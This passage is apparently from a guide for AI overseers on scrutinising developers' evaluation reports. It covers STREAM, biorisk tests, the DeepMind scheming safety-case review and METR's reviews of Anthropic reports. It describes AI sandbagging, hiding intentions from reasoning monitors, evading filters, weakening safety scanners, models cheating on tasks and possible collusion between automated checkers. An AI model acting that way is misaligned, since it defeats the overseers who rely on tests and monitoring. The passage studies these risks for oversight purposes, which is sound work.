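8. List what is absent. Include any test that appeared in the developer's previous card and has since disappeared. Ask how many tests the developer ran in total, since five passes picked from twenty tests are worth almost nothing. The list can go to the developer as a set of questions.

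### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a more formal checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test for chemical and biological abilities.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
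| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the results that would confirm or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and marking | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how well the marking held up against a second marker |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to bring out its ability |
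| Model performance | 3 | Typical and best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they did, or why there were none and what the developer used instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, forecasts, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, a developer that uses human markers can skip the criteria for automatic markers. STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could meet every criterion by thoroughly describing a worthless test.

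Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them separately graded every criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then settled the disagreements and sent the grades to the companies for comment.

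| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Parts of LAB-Bench (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A virology test and a weapons-knowledge test (its joint best) | 5 of 19 |

These were among the most detailed reports available, and the companies had written them before the standard existed. A report combining the best treatment of each criterion from all three would fully satisfy eight of the 23 criteria, partly satisfy another eight, and miss the other seven. The most notable omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what would have disproved the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" without showing any of them, so readers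 couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

A choice of test format that seems minor can change the result. OpenAI gave o3 the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work, in a version where the model picks a single answer. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59 percent, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped create the test, later ran a harder version in which a model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had named the format it used but had not explained how it might affect the scores, though SecureBio published its recommended format only after o3's card came out.

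Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and their grading partly subjective. Their results are a poor guide to any company's cards today, but the omissions they found are worth looking for.

### What the biological tests can tell a reader

Complete reporting would not help much if the tests themselves meant little. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined this for the research organisation Epoch AI by reading the model cards of eight companies. They found nothing about biological risk tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic described ten such tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini.

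Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Two of the three most common benchmarks were largely saturated, meaning models did so well that their scores barely distinguished them. Ho and Berg considered a low score reassuring but a high one ambiguous, because a model that can answer questions about virology may still give little help to an amateur in a laboratory.

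The other tests were often impossible to interpret. For example, Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. People with only the internet scored 25 percent, and the threshold for significant additional risk appeared to be a fivefold improvement, or 125 percent. Anthropic didn't say whether scores could exceed 100 percent, so readers couldn't tell whether any model could reach the threshold.

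Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution.

A blunter critique the same year argued that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' safety claims. The critic looked for explanations of why the biology and hacking results implied safety, and often found none. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the experts on at least three of the company's four biology tests, yet OpenAI did not explain why it still considered the model below its danger threshold. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without saying what score would have changed its conclusion.

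The critic also accused the companies of weak elicitation, but used hand-picked examples because outsiders could not see enough for a systematic survey. That accusation is harder to assess than the complaint about missing explanations, which readers can easily confirm from the reports, though missing explanations don't mean the models were dangerous.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest survey of what developers disclose is an annual index, whose latest edition came out in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to a model's effects after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney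 each scored 14.

The fall in scores probably overstates how much more secretive companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same caution and reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Companies that wrote their own submissions also scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort a company put into reporting.

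Many of the points in the total score are for matters such as energy use and data sources, so an overseer should not use it as a grade for safety evidence. The findings on testing are more useful. Companies published plenty of test results but seldom gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

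If a model saw the test questions during training, it will look more capable than it is on a test for dangerous abilities, which errs on the side of caution, but it will also look safer than it is on a test for good behaviour. OpenAI disclosed in the model card for GPT-6 Astra that it suspected such overlap when the model scored 100 percent on a hacking benchmark.

### What later cards have changed

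Some of these gaps have narrowed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes methods and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Ho and Berg had found none from the company. OpenAI now runs the virology test in SecureBio's preferred format, with 322 questions. The threshold is 31 percent, taken from human experts' scores. Astra scored 56 percent, or 63 percent with refusals counted as correct.

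Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, and still had not published one when Fortune (2025) reported on it in April. Reed and colleagues worked from a version of the card released on 27 June. By November Google was publishing more, including a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (Google DeepMind). The company described the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) as containing more essential information than its earlier cards.

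Readers can miss material that is spread over several documents. Google DeepMind's 2026 card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about the model's limitations, and they then have to work out which of those still apply. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health-test scores 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. It recorded the correction in a change log, but an overseer should still keep a copy of the version on which any decision was based.

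### Which omissions the developers' reasons cover

Developers have good reason to withhold details that would be dangerous to publish, such as the name of a pathogen, a marking guide that lists the steps to a weapon, or a model's successful answers. That danger doesn't justify leaving out the number of questions, the range of possible scores or the version tested. Developers can usually publish a sample question too, as Reed and colleagues point out, because they can black out the sensitive words. They may also worry that published questions will end up in training data, but one sample out of hundreds adds little to that risk.

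Trade secrecy is mainly a reason to leave out details of elicitation. The prompts and tools that get the most out of a model may be commercially valuable, and they might also help attackers. Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer show these details to an independent third party, which can then publicly confirm that the methods were sound. A developer could probably state how many times it ran a test without revealing any secrets.

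Lack of time can be a believable excuse for leaving details out of a model card at launch, but not for leaving them out three months later. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies release models on aggressive commercial schedules, and that both in-house teams and outside evaluators work under intense pressure. Some of the missing details would still take only minutes to add, because the developer could copy them from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

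None of these reasons justifies failing to state what evidence would have changed the developer's mind. Developers may reasonably prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than commit to a formula. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative list of results that would have signalled a higher risk. The developer could revise the list later.

### One claim from September 2026

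In the GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology, its category for models that could give novices meaningful help with known threats. It also concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical". A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. The second conclusion is the one to check, because it spares OpenAI from stronger safeguards.

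OpenAI bases it on four tests, each with its own scale.

| What the model has to predict | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which mammals' cell receptors three bat coronaviruses can use | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Which mutations will appear as a virus of bacteria evolves with its host | 9.40 (lower is more capable) | 13.13 |

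The four tests only partly match the claim. All of them are about biological design. None tests creative ideation, which OpenAI names as another bottleneck for anyone developing a new threat, and none requires the model to carry out an engineering process from start to finish. OpenAI calls the tasks proxies and acknowledges that the one on bacterial viruses is not directly relevant to a threat.

OpenAI does better on elicitation and model version. It tried several ways of bringing out the model's ability, and on the last three tests it also ran a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests. That version did not reach the thresholds either. OpenAI also says its results are a lower bound on what the model can do. The viral-shell test has the narrowest margin, so the number of runs and the uncertainty matter most there.

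The thresholds are the weakest part. OpenAI based those for the last three tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also used a statistical baseline for the bacterial virus test. For the virology test, it could use the scores of experts who had taken the test. OpenAI calls the new thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. Its account does not make clear whether it set them before seeing Astra's scores. It had started replacing its older tests before it began testing Astra, which makes it less likely that it picked the new tests to suit the result.

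OpenAI also published evidence that complicates its conclusion. Astra scored zero on one of the tests OpenAI was retiring, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 percent. Some interim versions had inferred from a variable's name that each problem had only one right answer. Astra's score may reflect the test more than the model's ability.

SecureBio, which tested Astra before release, found that the helpful-only version could rebuild published biological AI models to 83 percent of their original performance, compared with 69 percent for Sol. One answer on evading screening was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks, but its reviewers were unsure whether the method would work in practice. OpenAI does not explain how these findings affected its decision.

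A reader can conclude that Astra, as OpenAI tested it, fell short of OpenAI's thresholds on four prediction tasks, three of them by a wide margin. These results can show whether Astra could help an expert design a dangerous pathogen only if the tasks and thresholds are the right ones. An overseer could reasonably ask OpenAI when it set the thresholds and what result from SecureBio would have led it to treat Astra as Critical.

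## Testing the argument of a safety case

In an adversarial review, reviewers try to find out why a safety argument fails. They start by assuming the system is dangerous and look for good reasons to change their minds. A reader can check a model card one claim at a time, but the claims in a safety case depend on one another, so a mistake in one step can mean that a correct result elsewhere no longer supports the conclusion.

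*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes an unusually thorough public attempt to test a safety case's argument. In April 2026, six reviewers published their analysis of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme, meaning it couldn't do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the analysis for three months, which came to roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from public documents.

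DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a model would need both stealth as good as that of the best humans and basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and how people are using and watching it. It adds that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of both. Since the model would need both abilities, lacking either one would be enough to make it safe.

The seven steps below are in the order an overseer would take them. The six reviewers took all of these steps, though not always in this order.

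### Fix the decision and the scope

A reviewer should write down which decision the document is supposed to support and what it leaves out. The purpose of DeepMind's document was unclear, so each of its reviewers guessed, and together they came up with fourteen possibilities, from supporting the release to preventing regulation.

The critics chose to judge DeepMind's document by the standard for a release decision. If DeepMind meant it as a research paper, some of the criticisms are a little unfair. An overseer who asks for a safety case can avoid this problem by stating in the request which decision the case will inform.

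The scope was also unclear. The main claim in DeepMind's diagram of the argument was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". But most of the text was about harm through scheming, and the abstract used the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". Someone who read only the diagram might think the case also covered a person misusing the model.

A safety case needs an expiry date. DeepMind extended its case to the model's immediate successors for four months. In that time its engineers would presumably be trying to improve the models' planning and their understanding of their situation, because customers want both. The reviewers thought DeepMind should have said what new behaviour would invalidate the case.

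### Define the harm

Because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", the reviewers based their own threshold on New York's RAISE Act and a British government security agency's risk scale. DeepMind had written elsewhere only that a self-driving car crash would not count and human extinction would.

An overseer should set the threshold before looking for examples, because the threshold determines which ones count. The reviewers' threshold later ruled out one of their own examples.

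### Model the system and its setting

One way to test a safety case is to draw everything that stands between the model and the outside world. The reviewers' diagram had eleven components, including the software that assembles the model's instructions, its memory, the tools it can use, the monitors that watch it, and the people who give it work or can stop it. DeepMind had mainly tested one of them, the language model itself.

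The other ten matter because they can supply an ability that the model lacks. A model that can't work out where it is running may find the answer in its instructions or in notes saved from an earlier session. Software that breaks a job into small steps may make a harmful plan harder to notice, since no single step looks alarming. A model that fails every test of stealth and awareness on its own could therefore still have some of both abilities once it is in use.

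### Work out your own routes to harm

This works best when done before reading the developer's list, because someone who has seen the list will tend to add an item or two and may never notice that a whole kind of danger is missing. The reviewers recommend working independently for this reason, although they had already read DeepMind's case when they did it themselves.

They developed four routes in detail. In one, a model that writes code for Google weakens the company's safety tools, for example by adding a rule that makes a scanner skip certain files. This causes no harm until a more capable model arrives and the weakened tools fail to catch it.

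Another route involves no scheming. An engineer gives a coding agent too much access, and the agent changes a configuration setting. The change passes the automatic checks, a colleague approves it, and under ordinary traffic it brings down cloud services that airlines and hospitals depend on. The reviewers judged that the model would need neither stealth nor situational awareness for this. They called such accidents moderately plausible unless the company had extra protections, but they did not know what protections Google had.

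The overseer can also use the routes to decide how much evidence to demand. Car-safety engineers ask how bad a failure would be, how often people would be exposed to it, and whether anyone could stop it in time. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's case needed the kind of rigour that engineers apply to the most dangerous systems.

### List the defeaters

A reviewer can test a safety case by going through its argument one step at a time and writing down anything that would make a step false, known as a defeater. Two reviewers each took half of DeepMind's argument, then criticised each other's work. They listed twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. For instance, DeepMind had acknowledged that a model can act faster than people can watch, and that economic pressure might lead a company to supervise models less closely than it supervises staff.

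DeepMind nevertheless expected its case to hold for the near future. It did not estimate how much risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable. A developer deserves credit for publishing doubts about its own argument, but the overseer should treat them as open until someone answers them.

One of the most serious defeaters concerned the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind needed this premise to justify its high bar for stealth. If oversight stops everyone except the most skilled humans, a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as they are. DeepMind labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of general reasoning. They then looked for counter-examples:

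- **CrowdStrike, July 2024.** The security company sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were around two billion dollars or more.
- **Knight Capital, August 2012.** The trading firm installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million.

Nobody at CrowdStrike or Knight Capital needed to be stealthy. People at both companies had access to a powerful system, and the ordinary checks failed. The CrowdStrike case is enough to refute the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold.

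Both were accidents, so DeepMind could narrow its premise to deliberate sabotage. The reviewers briefly mention a case that would still be a problem for the narrower premise. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, hid enormous unauthorised bets from his employer, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008. DeepMind might reply that Kerviel was exceptionally good at concealment. An overseer would then want to know why Google's controls should work better on a model than the bank's controls worked on Kerviel.

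### Weigh each piece of evidence

A reader can judge each test result by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This comparison is central to Bayes' rule. The reviewers used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they thought exact probabilities would be too subjective.

DeepMind had eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them were versions of the same problem, in which the model had to recognise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers thought the eleven tests provided about as much evidence as three distinct ones.

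The difference can be large. Suppose a model with the dangerous ability would still fail each test half the time, and a model without it would always fail.

- Failing eleven independent tests multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by 2^11, or 2,048. An overseer who started at 50 percent would end at 99.95 percent.
- Failing three multiplies the odds by 2^3, or 8. The same overseer would end at 89 percent.

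The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a filter. They counted two others as weak evidence against DeepMind. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being caught.

Overall, the reviewers found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at the tasks DeepMind had designed. DeepMind needed to show that the model lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in actual use, and the reviewers found only weak confirmation of that. The two people who did the weighing said that it made them examine the evidence properly, but they didn't find the resulting grades directly useful and would do it again only if time allowed.

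### Write a counter-case

A list of twenty doubts, some of them small, is hard to act on. A counter-case turns the strongest ones into an argument for rejecting the developer's conclusion. It only has to show that the developer has not ruled out a bad outcome, not that one will happen.

The reviewers wrote three objections. The first was that DeepMind relied too heavily on tests of behaviour. DeepMind did not rule out that a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging would affect both halves of the evidence, because a model that hid its skill at stealth would probably hide its awareness too. DeepMind therefore could not count on one set of tests to catch what the other missed. The pharmacy's filter would have the same weakness if it failed on the drugs that confused the chatbot.

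The reviewers added that engineers usually have to show failure rates of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the 3/*n* rule, showing such a rate by testing alone would take three billion trials without a failure.

The second counter-case was that people will probably supervise a model less effectively than they supervise employees, because it produces more work than anyone can read and they come to trust it. The third was that testing a product is never enough in aviation or nuclear power, where regulators also want evidence about how the company builds and manages the product.

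The first counter-case may be too strong. If an overseer accepts it, no developer could justify a high-stakes release with tests of behaviour alone, however good the tests were. The reviewers seem comfortable with that, and they say the gaps they found are typical of the field. But an overseer who rejects a safety case on these grounds should be able to tell the developer what other evidence would be enough.

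The reviewers spent much of the four person-months replacing material that DeepMind had not supplied. They had spotted many of the problems on first reading, and they suggest that they might have sent the document back early and asked for the missing material if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind. An overseer with the power to refuse should do so, since there is little point in starting the fourth step if the decision, the harm or the system is still undefined after the third.

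### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had the cooperation that DeepMind's reviewers lacked. Between October 2025 and October 2026, it published four document reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first three, METR gave each major claim separate grades for the information provided, the quality of the reasoning, and whether METR agreed. An overseer can therefore tell when METR thought a conclusion was right but the argument for it was poor.

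METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the report by Bowman and colleagues on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covered Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), covered part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August 2026.

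| Review | What METR saw | Main dispute | What changed | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data, written answers, and one staff interview | The model might hide bad intentions by never writing them down | Anthropic revised the report, and METR's list went from 23 issues to 12 | It checked the text for confidential material and changed nothing |
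| March 2026 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | The model might behave well because it could tell it was in a test | Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped eight issues | It could veto or redact, and METR reworded one point |
| May 2026 | An unpublished supplement, the staff survey questions, and material from the March review | A small staff survey could not rule out dangerous abilities | METR dropped two issues because it expected Anthropic to correct the report | It could veto or redact, and did neither |
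| October 2026 | Only the internal version of the report | The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment | The report was already two months old | It could veto or redact and did neither, though METR made small wording changes |

The first review shows the value of asking a company to confirm its assumptions in writing. Anthropic relied partly on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they answer. If training had penalised a model for mentioning bad intentions there, the model might have learned to stop mentioning them while still having them. METR included this possibility on a checklist of assumptions, and Anthropic replied that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

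METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had managed only one interview by the time it published, and that employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's.

In March, METR worried that Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6's behaviour was not sensitive enough. While measuring the model's abilities, METR had found 19 attempts in which it cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way. METR suspected that other kinds of misbehaviour had gone unnoticed. Anthropic was also monitoring only about 10 percent of its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and METR recommended getting closer to 100 percent.

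METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### The missing survey answer

The May review is the most useful of the four for an overseer, because METR rejected Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model did so well on most of the company's automated tests that they could no longer show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

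Five of the employees had at first answered differently, three saying it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up only with them was like rerunning only the tests that a model failed. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. It still thought that employees might find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

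In its March review, METR wrongly stated that all five had changed their answers. While preparing the May review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR listed the miscount as a significant issue. It also wrote a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the report, but recommended that people read the original.

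One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the result. The design of the survey did more damage:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 40 percent chance would tick the same box as one who saw a chance of one in a million. Even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low.
- The form began by telling employees that their answers would help to decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
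- METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and these had made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

METR suggested adding an answer for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in any number. It also objected to the argument's logic. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but a model that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction might speed up research enough to create the same danger.

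METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests had shown limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science.

An overseer could reasonably accept METR's verdict on Opus 4.6 and still reject the next report if Anthropic used the same survey. METR's agreement can also obscure the fact that evidence from public use exists only after release, so it can't help anyone decide whether to release a model. A few months without incident are also weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that might happen once in fifty years.

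By October 2026, METR's agreement had become more grudging. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk from misalignment had probably been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples in the unpublished version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

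METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all four times, and in three of the reviews Anthropic could have stopped publication. There is no sign that Anthropic used this power to soften a verdict, although some people doubt METR's independence for other reasons. In March and May, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports. This is a useful safeguard because readers would have known that something was missing if METR had then published nothing.

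### When a critic is more useful than a neutral reviewer

DeepMind's reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, while METR tried to reach a balanced verdict. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed that two people who argue opposite sides can give a judge more information, for less money, than one neutral investigator. They assumed that the judge can't see how hard anyone worked and can base payment only on the final decision.

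Suppose the pharmacy chain is trying out its chatbot on a few hundred customers. It would offer the chatbot to everyone if it found strong evidence of safety, and stop if it found strong evidence of danger. If it found neither, or both, it would continue the trial. Looking for either kind of evidence costs £1,000 and succeeds 30 percent of the time.

The chain might hire one investigator to look for both kinds, with a bonus if the decision changes:

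- If the investigator looks for only one kind, the decision changes with probability 0.30.
- If the investigator looks for both, it changes with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, because finding both leaves the trial as it was.
- The second search adds only 0.12 to the chance of a bonus. The bonus must be at least 1,000 ÷ 0.12 = £8,333 to make that search worthwhile, and the chain would pay 0.42 × 8,333 = £3,500 on average.

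Or it might hire two advocates and pay one if it expands the service and the other if it stops:

- Each advocate wins with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
- Each bonus must be at least 1,000 ÷ 0.21 = £4,762. The chain would pay £1,000 per advocate on average, or £2,000 in total, which is exactly what the work costs.

The neutral investigator costs more because evidence from one search can cancel out evidence from the other. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would add nothing to the chance of a bonus, so no bonus of this kind could persuade the investigator to do both. An investigator who found both kinds of evidence would earn nothing by reporting both, so they would have a reason to hide one.

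In most reviews of AI systems, the developer argues for release. If every outsider is neutral, nobody argues as hard against it. This is a good reason for an overseer to pay at least one critic, and perhaps to pay for each serious defeater that holds up.

The argument depends on several conditions that overseers of AI often can't meet. The critic must have a real chance of finding a problem. If the developer has the model, the logs and the staff, and the critic has only a PDF, the overseer learns almost nothing from the critic's failure to find one. The critic must also be free to publish, or at least to report to the overseer without the developer's permission.

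The theory also depends on the judge being able to recognise good evidence. A purchasing manager who can't tell a sound objection from a merely clever one may simply side with whoever argues better, and the developer can usually afford to hire better people to argue its case. Such a manager may get more from a reviewer like METR, which also says whether it believes the conclusion. A critic whose pay depended on blocking Opus 4.6 would have had no reason to mention its months of uneventful use. An overseer with its own technical staff needs an outside verdict less and can make better use of a critic.

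### Cost, speed and skill

Four person-months of work costs very little compared with training a frontier model, but it covered only one round of comments on one document. Delay is a bigger problem. The review of DeepMind's case appeared thirteen months after Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR was faster, taking about three weeks in March and just over seven weeks for the May review, but by then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, which METR noted was outside the scope of both the report and the review.

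Reviewers with the right experience may be hard to find. In the DeepMind review, the people who knew most about AI, model testing and safety engineering noticed most on first reading. Some of the team had never worked on a safety case. METR did not examine closely whether AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and hacking.

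*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests that a new team should first practise on a small safety case that another team has already reviewed, then compare results. An overseer could go further and plant a few errors in the practice case. The share of planted errors that the team found would be a rough guide to how much weight to give its review if it found no errors in a real safety case.

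Reviewers have not settled on a common method. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case compared it with what engineers expect for cars and aircraft, and it did badly. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports by asking whether each problem was serious enough to change its view of the conclusion, and found that none was. Neither team applied its method to the other company's document, so an overseer can't tell whether DeepMind's argument was worse or just had stricter reviewers.

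AI models could make reviews cheaper and faster. Anthropic's August 2026 report already has a section for Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Claude's approval should count for very little, because Anthropic built it and it may share whatever fault the company is looking for. Specific objections from Claude are more useful, since a person can check them. In March, METR advised Anthropic to use several different models for its important automated checks, to reduce the risk that they would collude or miss the same thing, and to have people verify the results.

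A reviewer of either kind can only test the material it receives. METR acknowledged in 2025 that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not stop a developer who was trying to game the review. It has since had much wider access, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But it found out about one of the significant issues it reported, the missing survey answer in the spring, only because Anthropic told it.

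## Getting access to what the developer has not published

An outsider's access determines which of the developer's claims they can check, and it ranges from a login that any customer could buy to a desk in the developer's office. If METR's reviewers had had the survey file, they could have counted the answers and noticed that one was missing.

### Five levels of access

| Level | What the evaluator has | Claims the evaluator can check | What stays out of reach |
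|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Model cards, risk reports, blog posts | Whether the conclusion follows from the published evidence | Whether that evidence is accurate and complete |
| Ordinary use | The model as customers get it | How the product behaves, including what it refuses to do | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Deeper technical access | A version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, perhaps its internal workings | The upper limit of a dangerous ability, and how much the safeguards help | How the developer trained the model and uses it in-house |
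| Internal documents and interviews | Files and staff that the developer agrees to provide | How many tests the developer ran, and whether staff agree with the report | Anything the evaluator didn't know to ask for |
| Embedded evaluators | A company laptop, internal tools, daily contact with staff | Whether everyday practice matches the report, and which results the report leaves out | Systems the developer keeps closed, and often the right to publish everything |

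A careful reader can infer some unpublished information from public documents. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, combined this figure with some standard economic assumptions and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The inference assumes that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025 and no wordier, which nobody can check without reading the code.

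As an ordinary user, the pharmacy chain's reviewer could ask the chatbot thousands of questions, but would have to trust that the developer was selling the same version it had supplied for testing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer has a commercial motive to swap versions, because the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in safety tests. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about its design.

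The reviewer also has information to protect. The developer usually runs the model on its own computers, so it can see the test questions and could train the next version on them. Bucknall and colleagues say there is a privacy problem when the reviewer requires information that the developer wants to keep private. It becomes a mutual privacy problem if the developer also requires information that the reviewer wants to keep private. For example, the reviewer might need the table of approved doses, while the developer asks to see the questions before it allows the test. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements neglect the reviewer's privacy.

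Deeper technical access can save a lot of testing. Suppose the right answer to a question is two tablets, and the chatbot has a 1 percent chance of writing "8" instead. A reviewer who asks the question 100 times still has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of never seeing the mistake. A reviewer who can read the model's probabilities for each possible next word would see the 1 percent on the first attempt. Access to the training data also lets a reviewer check whether the model worked out an answer or was trained on it.

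Real evaluations often mix levels of access. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic gave it ten business days with the model and its visible reasoning. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

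An evaluator who relies on requesting documents can't ask for a result that nobody has mentioned, which was the FAA's problem with the 737 MAX. An evaluator who works inside the company and can search its files might find such a result by accident.

### Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, outside evaluators would see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

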